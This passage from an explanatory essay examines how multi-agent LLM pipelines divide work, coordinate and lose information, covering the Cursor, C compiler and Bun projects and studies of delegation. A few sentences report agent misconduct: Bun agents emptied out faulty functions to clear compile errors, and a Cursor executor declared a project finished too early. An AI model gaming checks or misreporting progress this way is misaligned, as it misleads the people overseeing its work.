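Here ψ₁ is an estimate of the decision's true success rate, and ψ₀ is the estimate for a decision that failed all n times. One success in one attempt gives about 0.83, while four successes in four attempts give more than 0.99, although the observed success rate is 100 per cent in both cases.

The second reward compares the cost of everything that follows the decision with the average cost of the alternatives. An unnecessary worker therefore counts against the lead even if it runs in parallel, unlike in the Kimi Team's measure. The third reward, called completeness, checks only that the plan has the right format and runs, so a plan that left out half of the milestone could still earn it.

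On seven benchmarks covering mathematics, simulated household and shopping tasks, and research questions, E3-Orch beat the strongest rival by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It also scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as much per cost-weighted token of worker output. Its gains were smaller than the Kimi Team's, but most of its rivals were multi-agent systems, several with trained lead agents, so the difference doesn't show that its method is worse.

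One of those rivals, MAS-Zero, had an untrained lead, so comparing it with E3-Orch gives a rough idea of what training adds. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, E3-Orch scored 45.7 and MAS-Zero scored 33.5 with the same GPT-5-mini workers. The systems differ in other ways too. Two rivals with trained leads scored only 31.2 and 34.2, so training evidently doesn't help much unless it rewards the right decisions.

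The cost reward seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained the lead without it, average scores fell by less than two points in each group of benchmarks, but the workers' token use rose by between 24 and 82 per cent.

### Better instructions for the same workers

Gao and colleagues also tested improving only the lead's information. They condensed earlier SwarmBench runs into notes containing workflows for each type of task, practical tips, and profiles of what each worker model did well. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.00 to 16.42 on failure diagnosis and from 48.19 to 54.65 on the long article, but by only 0.25 points on the document questions. The same notes improved 14 of 16 results for four other leads. Leaving out the profiles lowered scores the most, so knowing the workers' abilities seems important for delegating to them.

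The notes came from SwarmBench itself, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with its tasks. Advice for one task could also lower performance on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.05 on the web table task without notes and 11.42 with notes from the document questions.

A trained lead may have the same difficulty outside its training conditions. Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten leads in SwarmBench, both overall and on the web table. Its web score of 12.05 isn't comparable with the 79.0 in its developers' own test, because SwarmBench used a selection of the items, weaker workers and a lead without tools. But eight other leads did better under the same restrictions. Perhaps Kimi K2.5 learned to direct workers much like itself and is worse at directing unfamiliar ones. E3-Orch handled a change of workers better. It kept its advantage when GPT-5-mini replaced the worker model it had trained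 with, although it was still running in its own software.

The coherence of these groups therefore depends heavily on the lead, and the workers can do little to repair a bad division of labour. E3-Orch shows its workers the overall task but instructs them not to attempt anything beyond their own sub-task, so a worker that detected a gap would have to leave it unfilled. The *Pheidole* ants described earlier, by contrast, make up a shortage of soldiers without any ant having to detect it.

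This dependence shows that the fit between the parts is one-sided. In both trained systems, the lead learned to use the workers it had, but the workers didn't change to suit the lead or one another. The cells of a body, by contrast, have evolved together, so each is adapted to the others. The dependence doesn't show that the workers are in conflict, however. Neither of the two workers that duplicated the 2025 research gained anything at the other's expense, and a better brief alone would have prevented the duplication.

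## Workers in parallel: clashing choices and duplicated work

Workers with separate context windows can together cover more ground than one agent, and in less time. Anthropic reported that running three to five workers in parallel, each making several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex queries. Separate windows also protect workers from one another's early errors. A single agent that starts from a wrong assumption may go on collecting material that fits it, while a worker that has never read that material can start from a different assumption. But separate windows don't protect workers from errors in the briefs they receive.

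Workers running in parallel can't see one another's choices, so they may make conflicting ones. Suppose one worker lists the AI agent companies in Europe and another lists those in Asia, and neither brief says whether a large software firm with a single agent product counts. If one worker includes such firms and the other leaves them out, each list is reasonable, but a comparison of the two continents is misleading.

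### Cognition's case against parallel workers

In June 2025 Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers against this kind of pipeline. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Walden Yan (2025) gave the example of building a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker is assigned the background but misunderstands its brief and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another is assigned the bird and produces one that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

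Yan argued that sending both workers the user's original request is not enough, because in a real product the request usually develops over a long conversation, and the lead may have looked things up before it split the task. Any of those details could change what a brief means. He therefore recommended sharing an agent's full trace, the record of everything it has read and done. Even then, the bird and the background could come out in different visual styles, because neither worker sees what the other is drawing.

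The argument has three premises:

1. Every action settles details that the instructions left open.
2. Workers running at the same time can't see which details the others are settling.
3. Details settled separately can conflict, and conflicting details make a bad product.

Yan concluded that developers should by default use one agent working in a single continuous thread. For very long tasks, he suggested adding a second model to compress the history. He also considered having parallel agents resolve conflicts by discussing them, as human engineers do, but thought the agents of 2025 couldn't do this reliably.

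The second premise is the easiest to weaken. A lead can settle the visual style before any worker starts, and workers can look up one another's decisions in a shared file. But no lead can anticipate every detail, so the argument's strength depends on how many choices remain open and how often the workers' parts must fit together.

Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, narrowed the advice. He still thought that groups of many agents writing at once were fragile and little used, but he now recommended having extra agents contribute information or criticism while "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the product.

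Yan's main example is a reviewer that starts with an empty context window and reads Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 per cent of which are severe. Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer and the coding agent start with no shared context, an exception to the earlier advice to share everything. Yan explains that models reason less well as their context grows, and a coding agent may have been filling its window for hours. The reviewer starts with a short context and can question instructions that the coding agent simply followed. The coding agent then uses its longer history to decide which of the reported bugs to fix.

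Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large task among "child" Devins. This fits the single-writer rule less well, since the children presumably write code too. According to Yan, managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context about the code, and they treated the children as having access to the same information. Children also didn't pass on findings that other children needed. Cognition was still working on all of these problems in April 2026.

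### Why writing is harder to divide than reading

Anthropic published its account of the Research system the day after Cognition's first post, and the two are more compatible than their titles suggest. The system's workers mostly read. If two open the same web page, the pipeline wastes tokens, but the page doesn't change and the lead can leave out the repeated finding. Only the lead combines the findings into an answer, so the system follows the single-writer rule that Cognition later proposed.

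Coding workers edit a shared codebase. If two of them edit the same function, one may overwrite the other's work, or the two edits may together break the program. Each edit also changes the code that the other workers build on. Anthropic said in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do, and that tasks with many dependencies between agents were a poor fit for multi-agent systems.

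Three projects in 2026 nevertheless had many agents writing at once. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser built by Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an Anthropic researcher's project to build a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. The third project translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, gives a detailed account in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

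| Project | Who directed the agents | Agents at once | Duration | Code produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Planner agents, after a version with equal agents failed | Several hundred | About a week | Over 1 million lines |
| C compiler | No lead agent; Carlini gave some agents special roles | 16 | Two weeks | 100,000 lines |
| Bun | Sumner, through scripted workflows | About 64 | 11 days | About 1 million lines |

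All three accounts come from employees of companies that sell coding agents, and the projects are far from typical. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 per cent of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a human intervened.

The projects relied on version control, software that stores a shared codebase and records each saved set of changes as a commit. Git is the most common example. When two agents change the same lines, the software reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the combined version should be. The term doesn't imply that the agents have rival interests.

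### Cursor: from equal agents to planners

Cursor began without a lead agent. Agents of equal rank read a shared file to see what the others were doing, then locked it while they claimed a task and updated the file, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Lin reports that agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and that 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks and had the software reject an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still made only small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

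A longer account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, follows the designs that came next. In one, a planner wrote a complete plan, an executor directed workers to carry it out, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up each round and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems. Cursor then removed the separate planner and had the executor plan as well. With so many jobs, the executor sometimes stopped creating workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early. (The Kimi Team saw a similar tendency in leads during training.)

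In the final browser design, a root planner was responsible for the whole project and could hand parts of it to subplanners, which could divide their parts again. Planners wrote no code. Each worker completed one task on its own copy of the codebase, without communicating with other workers, then reported to the planner that had assigned the task.

Agents still interfered with one another. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could stall the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and disrupted one another's repairs. Cursor then allowed a small, steady number of errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon. It had also tried using an integrator agent to check and merge everyone's changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for one agent. The planners therefore assigned the work without a central check on every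 change.

In July 2026 Cursor compared this system with a revised one by having both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes two ways planners clashed. Some didn't know about each other and built the same component twice in different ways, which Cursor calls "split-brain" design. Others knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes to the same files.

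With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The old system split its code into 54 packages, including three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. The new one settled on nine packages early and never added another.

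To achieve this, Cursor instructed planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no question was settled in more than one delegated part. Agents recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that depended on a decision contained a compiler-checked reference to the document. When workers' edits collided, a neutral agent merged them, because the workers tended either to overwrite the other edit or to abandon their own. Cursor also wrote its own version control system to handle the volume of commits. Lin tested these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

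### The C compiler: no lead

Carlini used no lead agent. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed that task, Git forced the second agent to choose a different one. This system seems to have worked better than Cursor's lock, probably because each file reserved only one task, so agents with different tasks didn't have to wait for one another.

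Most agents picked whatever seemed like the next obvious problem. This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could choose a different failure. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one huge test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

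Carlini divided this task using GCC, an established compiler he could trust to be right. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the random selection. If it failed, the program could move some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

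The agents often wrote functions that already existed. Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and others to work on documentation, speed and overall design. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block commits that damaged working code. The finished compiler, which cost just under $20,000, could build Linux and passed 99 per cent of the tests in most suites. But it still depended on GCC for a few steps, and attempts to extend it kept breaking existing features.

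### Bun: a script, a guide and a list of errors

Sumner directed his agents through about 50 dynamic workflows, which are programs with the plan already written into the code. He watched the agents' output and had Claude edit the workflow whenever a mistake recurred.

The first full run went wrong after about two minutes. One agent used a Git command that sets uncommitted changes aside, another used a command that restores them, and then an agent used one that discards them. All the agents shared one copy of the codebase, so each command affected every agent's files. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner banned these commands, allowed agents to commit only specific files, and divided the agents among four copies, 16 to each.

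The agents had few design choices left to disagree about. Before the translation started, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should become patterns in Rust, which Claude then wrote up as a guide. Other agents produced a table specifying how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The agents also had an original file to imitate for every new one. Of the three projects, this one best answers Cognition's argument, because it settled most of the details before the workers could settle them differently. A team inventing a new product can't do the same, because it has no original to work from.

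The translated code didn't compile at first, and reorganizing it into packages revealed about 16,000 errors. A workflow saved the compiler's error messages to a file, grouped them by package and divided them among the 64 agents. Using the compiler's list replaced much of the work a lead would otherwise have done to split up the task. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

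The last stage used Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the new version once every test passed. The work cost about $165,000. It also introduced 19 known regressions (faults the old version didn't have), all of which the team later fixed.

### Waste, checking and spare capacity

Redundant work is wasted if it adds nothing to the result. It provides an independent check if the second effort can expose an error in the first, and spare capacity if it lets the group continue when an agent fails. The two workers that both researched 2025 supply chains produced waste, but a lead could have used the second report as a check by comparing their findings and investigating the differences.

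Waste is easy to find in these accounts, as with the 16 fixes for one kernel bug and Cursor's duplicated components. Keeping every agent informed can also be wasteful. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that if five agents each receive an 8,192-token plan at each of 50 steps, they use 5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens, mostly on text that hasn't changed. Parakhin proposes letting only one agent at a time change a document, and having the others fetch it again only when they need it and their copy is out of date. This saved 84 to 95 per cent of the tokens in the main simulations, which involved no real agents.

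The Bun project deliberately assigned two reviewers to check each agent's work. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. In one case, a reviewer found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

A second reviewer adds more when it misses different bugs from the first. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a bug. Both will miss it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they always miss the same bugs, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Copies of one model probably fall in between. Yan thinks they share less bias than one might expect, because their contexts differ so much. Lin reports that Cursor also tried reviewers running on different models and found that no single kind caught everything.

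Bun's regressions suggest that copies of a model share some blind spots. According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Rust's release builds leave out one type of check, including any useful work inside it, whereas Zig's still do that work. Several copies of a model could plausibly all miss this difference when comparing the two versions, although the test suite missed it too.

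There is less evidence for spare capacity. One of Lin's design principles is that the system must withstand the failure of individual agents, with others recovering the work or trying another approach. Workers are interchangeable in all three projects, so this should be possible, but none of the accounts describes deliberately removing agents to see how well the rest coped. Carlini once saw an agent accidentally shut down its own process and end its loop. Any work it had already sent to the shared codebase would have survived, but because of version control more than because there were other agents.

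### What kept the work in order

The compiler project shows that agents can produce a large working program without a lead agent. Task files, Git and tests provided most of the coordination. Carlini says he spent most of his effort designing the tests and feedback. The developer kiankyars (2026), who ran parallel agents on a database project, similarly called tests "the anti-entropy force".

Lin compares some of Cursor's methods to stigmergy, in which insects such as termites coordinate by changing their surroundings and responding to each other's changes. Cursor's agents maintain a shared guide, and every new agent receives the guide's index when it starts. Even a pipeline with planners can therefore get part of its order from the kind of dispersed control found in insect colonies. The comparison is limited because people built most of these surroundings. When the compiler agents got stuck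 on the kernel, Carlini, rather than the agents, found a way to divide the task.

Cursor's early failure is the best evidence that a lead agent also contributes something. Cursor's agents avoided difficult work when they all had equal roles, and separating planners from workers largely solved this. Carlini's agents also had equal roles but made steady progress, perhaps because their test suites had already divided a difficult project into many small failures to fix. If nothing else divides the work, a planner has to.

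Both of Cursor's systems had planners in the SQLite comparison, but the old one still produced tens of thousands of merge conflicts. Tests wouldn't have revealed the whole problem, because a duplicated component that works correctly will pass any test of what the program does. With Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both systems eventually passed every query in a test suite that Cursor had kept hidden from the agents, but the old system needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one needed 9,908. Locking a task won't stop another agent from doing the same work under a different name. Somebody has to ensure that the group settles each design question only once, and in the new system that was the planners' job.

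Yan points out that the browser and the compiler had a simple, verifiable measure of success, which most real software lacks. Bun had one too. When a task has no such measure, such as writing a report with a coherent argument, version control can show that two workers disagree but can't determine which is right. The lead or a person then has to do more to keep the work consistent.

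## Reporting back: what the lead learns, checks and loses

After the workers report, the lead either writes its answer or assigns more work. Unless it can open the sources itself, it must decide from the reports alone.

### What a short report leaves out

Suppose a user wants to know whether to buy a small company, and the lead divides the company's documents among five workers. Each worker reads 100,000 tokens and sends back 1,000. Together the workers read 500,000 tokens, and the lead receives 5,000, or 1 per cent. This compression is much of the reason for having workers, since 500,000 tokens wouldn't fit in a 200,000-token context window.

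Suppose the annual accounts, which worker 1 reads, put last year's revenue at $40 million, while a loan agreement among worker 4's documents puts it at $34 million. Worker 1 reports the revenue because its brief is about the accounts. Worker 4's brief is about debts, so it reports the size of the loan and the repayment date but leaves out the revenue. Both reports are accurate. The lead then gives the user the $40 million figure, and the conflict between the two documents goes undetected.

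However capable the lead is, it can't recover the missing figure from these reports. The general result behind this is the data processing inequality, from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the workers have to go on, and M the reports they write from it. The reports can reflect Y only through C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, summarizing material can't add information about the answer and may remove some. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to agents and derive a limit on errors. Anyone holding all of C could write the same reports and then reason as the lead does, so the lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest achievable from M.

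The two sides of the inequality are equal when the reports keep everything relevant to Y, so a summary doesn't necessarily lose anything important. If the user had asked only which of five companies had the highest revenue, reporting each company's revenue would be enough.

The inequality also does not imply that one agent reading everything would do better in practice. It compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that if a single agent handles its context badly enough, a well-designed group may recover more of the relevant information. The inequality applies to one fixed set of reports, whereas a lead can ask for more.

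### When a short report is enough

Whether a short report is enough depends on how the pieces of evidence combine. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. The agents could determine whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but exchanging only their estimates loses all of that information, which amounts to one bit.

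Chu and Shen tested this on 60 combinations of orders and products that also involved capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probability estimates produced the right answer in 44 cases, while passing on the specifications produced the right answer in all 60.

In another task, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and reporting only their estimates lost no information. In a simplified version, suppose a fault initially has a 50 per cent chance and all three agents report a 70 per cent chance. The odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. The reader doesn't need the sensor readings, because each is evidence by itself. A connector type, however, is evidence only when combined with the other connector type, and the $34 million in the loan agreement also has to be combined with other information.

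A worker can more easily choose what to send if it knows what the reader is looking for. In a third task, one agent held a manual of 16 or 64 entries and a second agent knew an error code. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code, the second agent got 74 of 100 cases right. When the first agent received the code before sending entries, the second agent got all 100 right. The advantage disappeared when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit. This result favours briefs that explain what the lead will do with the report, and workers that stay available for follow-up questions. But the lead in the invented example has no reason to ask worker 4 about revenue.

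### Conflicts that don't reach the lead

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often conflicts of this kind disappear. They took 11 tasks from a legal benchmark in which agents review a folder of documents and report any warning signs. In each folder, they changed several recurring numbers in some documents but not others, creating 73 conflicts across the 11 tasks.

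Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice in each of three arrangements, at similar cost. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, the lead could delegate or read the documents itself. In the third, the lead could not open any documents and had to delegate to workers, each of which had its own set. The table gives percentages of the 438 cases in each arrangement.

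| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Both figures reached the lead or single agent | Final report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2 | 50.2 | 16.2 |
| Optional delegation | 62.8 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| Compulsory delegation | 68.7 | 24.4 | 13.2 |

Compulsory delegation led the group to read more relevant material. But the workers reported both figures for only 106 of the 301 pairs they had read between them. This large drop between reading and reporting is a firmer finding than the difference in the last column, which is small, at 71 conflicts for the single agent and 58 for compulsory delegation.

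The group flagged more conflicts than the single agent only when one worker had read both figures. In those 111 cases, the group flagged 38 conflicts and the single agent flagged 25. In the other 190 cases, where no worker had read both, the group flagged 19 and the single agent flagged 36.

When both figures reached the lead, the final report flagged 72 per cent of the conflicts if one worker had supplied the pair, but only 17 per cent if the figures came from different workers. This is probably because a worker with both figures could point out the discrepancy itself. Delegation isn't the only cause of missed conflicts, since the single agent had both figures in its context 220 times but flagged only 71 conflicts.

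Strict boundaries between briefs prevent duplicated searches, as in the semiconductor example, but here they also reduced the chance that one worker would see both figures. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only model that created workers in every run when it had the choice. It flagged 30.1 per cent of conflicts under optional delegation, compared with 17.8 per cent under compulsory delegation and 15.8 per cent when it worked alone. With optional delegation, its lead could give workers overlapping documents and also read the sources itself. But compulsory delegation changed several conditions at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change lowered the rate.

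### Failures the lead can't see

Reports can also leave out what went wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on lists of facts to look up, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. The facts were independent of each other, so the lead had nothing to reconcile. It received each worker's final answer without the searches behind it.

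On facts from before the models' training cutoffs, leads that had to delegate and single agents both scored 77 per cent for accuracy. On more recent facts, single agents scored 75 per cent and the delegating leads 66 per cent.

Some of the trouble came from websites that refused access. Single agents still answered about 73 per cent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 per cent under compulsory delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site. In one case, a lead sent a worker to the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The worker didn't report this, so the lead repeated the request and the site blocked it again. Search limits may explain part of the difference, because each worker had only two searches and three page visits, while a single agent could use fewer on easy items and more on hard ones.

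A bare answer can also hide a mistake in the brief. When a user's list included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, a GPT-5 lead prompted its worker for the release year of a song with that title. The worker returned 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel. A lead can also leave details out of the brief. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) traced failures in 29 of 292 software builds to details that the lead had but never passed to the worker.

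Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report pages they couldn't open. On questions about recent growth figures, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35 to 44 per cent when it had to delegate, still far below the 89 per cent it achieved working alone. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73 to 64 per cent. Fuller reports apparently help only if the lead can use them.

### Files instead of retellings

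Anthropic compares the loss from repeated summarizing to the "game of telephone", in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it from one to the next. In a pipeline, the worker summarizes its sources and the lead rewrites that summary for its answer. Extra layers of workers add more retellings. If each retelling preserves 90 per cent of the relevant details, three in a row preserve about 73 per cent (0.9³).

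Anthropic recommends that workers save their full output as files and send the lead a short reference to each, particularly for structured output such as code, reports and charts. The lead then doesn't have to copy the output, so it can't introduce errors by doing so. This also saves tokens.

A file preserves information, but the lead can use only what it has opened. In the invented example, the lead has at most 195,000 tokens of context left after reading the reports, enough to read one worker's 100,000 tokens of sources but not two workers'. It would also need a reason to open the loan agreement. Files therefore work best for output that can go to the user unchanged, or when the lead already has a specific item to look up. Asking workers for much longer reports instead would risk overloading the lead.

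### Waiting for the slowest worker

The lead may also learn things too late to act on them. In the 2025 Research system, the lead couldn't redirect its workers partway because the agent loop doesn't call the model again until the tool call that started the workers returns. Until then, the lead's history contains nothing new.

Suppose four of the five workers finish within five minutes and the last takes twenty. If the first report shows that another buyer has already bought the company, the lead receives that report only after twenty minutes, when the other workers have finished work that no longer matters. By then, the lead can change only the next round.

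When workers run in the background, as they now do in Claude Code, the lead can keep working. Anthropic expected this to make it harder to coordinate results, keep the agents' information consistent and contain errors. A lead that acts on the first report may have to reverse its decision after the third. It also needs updates from unfinished workers to steer them well, but too many can cause problems, and Anthropic's early agents distracted one another with excessive updates.

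### Combining and checking

A lead that combines its workers' reports into one answer without checking whether their claims are true will pass their errors on to the user. In the study by Stojanovska and colleagues, the right book, a 2026 novel called *The Calamity Club*, appeared three times in one worker's search results, but the worker guessed 1913 as the release year. The lead adopted the guess.

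*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) discusses two methods that address how a lead combines workers' reports. Both rely on language-model summaries, which the paper calls "lossy and uncalibrated". It finds no method that explicitly models how uncertain each worker's claims are, so a guess can carry as much weight as a well-supported fact.

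A lead can check a report against its own memory, but its memory may be less reliable than the worker's search. One gpt-oss-120b lead dated a 2016 book to 2022 and so rejected the correct date. Leads challenged correct answers in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. They more often sent the same task out again after receiving a correct answer, doing so 8.8 per cent of the time for recent facts.

*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) gives these jobs to separate model calls. The lead never attempts the problem itself. It can only assign a new worker a particular approach, have a worker compare earlier answers and write a better one, or propose an answer as final. A proposed answer goes to a verifier, another call to the same model, with instructions to assume the answer is wrong and look for the reason. The verifier receives only the problem and the proposed answer, so a persuasive but faulty argument can't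 affect its verdict. If it rejects the answer, its own answer is added to the candidates and the work continues.

For questions with short answers, another model call condenses each worker's reasoning into numbered steps for the lead and marks any claim the worker made without support. This lets the lead see weak points that it could not see from the answer alone.

Meng and Zhang tested ODSA on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The table shows average percentage accuracy over three runs. The method in the second row costs about as much as ODSA but has no lead. The model answers each question several times independently, and then one call combines the answers.

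| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| Independent answers, then one combining call | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| ODSA without the verifier | 64.0 | 46.0 | 72.0 |
| ODSA | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 |

ODSA improved on a single call by 4.7 to 18.0 points here, and by 0.6 to 14.0 points on 50 programming problems, at 9 to 22 times the cost. Its advantage over combining independent answers was much less consistent. When at least one candidate was correct, ODSA returned a correct answer about 81 per cent of the time, more often than any method Meng and Zhang compared it with.

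The verifier's contribution is unclear. Removing it lowered accuracy for two models and raised it for the third, but all three differences were within the variation between runs. A verifier has little to test when it sees only the answer to a very hard question, so it may almost have to solve the problem again. Similarly, the lead's prompt ranks a comparison above a verifier's objection because the worker making the comparison has read the steps behind every answer.

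ODSA also has every worker attempt the whole problem instead of splitting it, so the verifier can judge a complete answer. In the invented example, a verifier given only the user's question and the $40 million figure couldn't detect the contradiction, because it is in a document the verifier doesn't have. To check a divided task, somebody has to go back to the sources or give workers overlapping material.

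### The lead's picture and the group's

When Zhang and colleagues made delegation compulsory, the lead had much less information than the group had read in total, but no worker had all of it either. When no worker had read both figures, it is misleading to say that the group "knew" about the conflict, because no member could have noticed it without information from another.

A lead could receive everything and still misunderstand it. Chu and Shen gave a reader a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it still got 3 of 25 questions wrong until they allowed it more reasoning. A lead may also misjudge how much its workers contribute. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether a group would succeed without some of its agents. On PlanCraft, 30 to 52 per cent of the predictions were wrong, mostly because the models expected the reduced group to succeed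 when it failed.

Seeley's conditions for central control include a decision-maker that can receive scattered information and integrate it. A pipeline's lead only partly meets these conditions. It receives just what the workers select to send, and it seems better at using a connection one worker has already made than at connecting two reports itself.

A honeybee swarm chooses a nest site without such a decision-maker, but its problem is more like the sensor problem than the connector problem, because one scout can judge a whole cavity by herself. When two facts matter only in combination, a single agent must have both. In a centralized pipeline, that agent must be the lead or a worker whose brief happens to cover both facts.

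## Where the fault lies when a pipeline fails

The lead gives the pipeline's final answer, but the mistake behind a wrong answer may have happened much earlier and elsewhere in the pipeline. Attributing the failure means finding the decision, or the handover between agents, that caused it. Developers need this information to decide what to repair.

An error often originates with a different agent from the one that states it. When a GPT-5 lead wrote its worker a brief about a song instead of a novel, the wrong year appeared in the worker's report, but the fault was in the brief. The invented company purchase is harder to judge. The fault could lie in the handover, which lost the second revenue figure, or in how the lead divided the documents, which left no worker to compare them.

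### Tracing an error to its source

Suppose a worker reports at step 3 that a firm opened in 1997, when the correct year is 1979. The lead accepts the date at step 4 and sends other workers to search archives from the wrong decades. The pipeline stops at step 20 because it has found no records. The last log entries are all failed searches, and none mentions the date. Either correcting the report at step 3 or having the lead check it at step 4 would have saved the run. The worker is therefore at fault if we blame the earliest error, but the lead is if we blame the last missed chance to catch it.

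*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which agents worked in sequence on a forecast, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Sometimes no single step is faulty. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions among components that all work as designed.

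A faulty run often finishes without an error message, so the software gives little help in locating the fault. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), language models acting as judges can also disagree about why a run failed, even when given the same final response and correct answer.

People do better, but they disagree too. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds independently looked for the point of failure in each run. All three chose the same point in 73.88 per cent of cases, and at least two did in 95.90 per cent. Their agreement on the main type of failure had a kappa of 0.62. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.62 still reflects considerable disagreement.

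The DoVer method uses a more direct test, which is to change one message or plan and rerun the rest. But agents rarely behave identically twice, so a single successful rerun could be luck.

### The MAST taxonomy

Many later studies classify failures with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST sorts failures by what went wrong, not by who was responsible. According to Parakhin, it covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks.

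MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design issues make up 44.2 per cent of the failures. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains that these include agents violating the task or their role, and runs without a proper stopping condition. Inter-agent misalignment, at 32.3 per cent, includes agents ignoring each other's input or drifting away from the task. The remaining 23.5 per cent are task verification failures, in which agents check results badly or not at all.

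These shares don't show how much of the fault lies with leads and how much with workers. A lead's vague brief and a worker's failure to follow a clear one can both count as system design failures. Verification could be the job of the lead, a separate agent or the surrounding software.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Kim and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.88 for the taxonomy, presumably between human annotators. A language model then labelled the full set of traces, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that it agreed with experts 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The percentage is probably higher than the kappa because most failure modes are absent from most traces, and it is easy to agree that a failure mode is absent.

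MAST describes an older generation of systems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists AutoGen and ChatDev among MAST's frameworks, both of which date from 2024 or earlier. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes AutoGen with systems in which a lead dispatches the tasks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes MAST's systems in general as sharing an orchestrator and a workspace, although "orchestrator" could here mean ordinary software. It adds that some of MAST's failure modes, such as a conversation unexpectedly restarting, don't arise when each agent has its own context. Current workers usually have their own context, so MAST's 2025 percentages are a poor guide to how today's pipelines fail.

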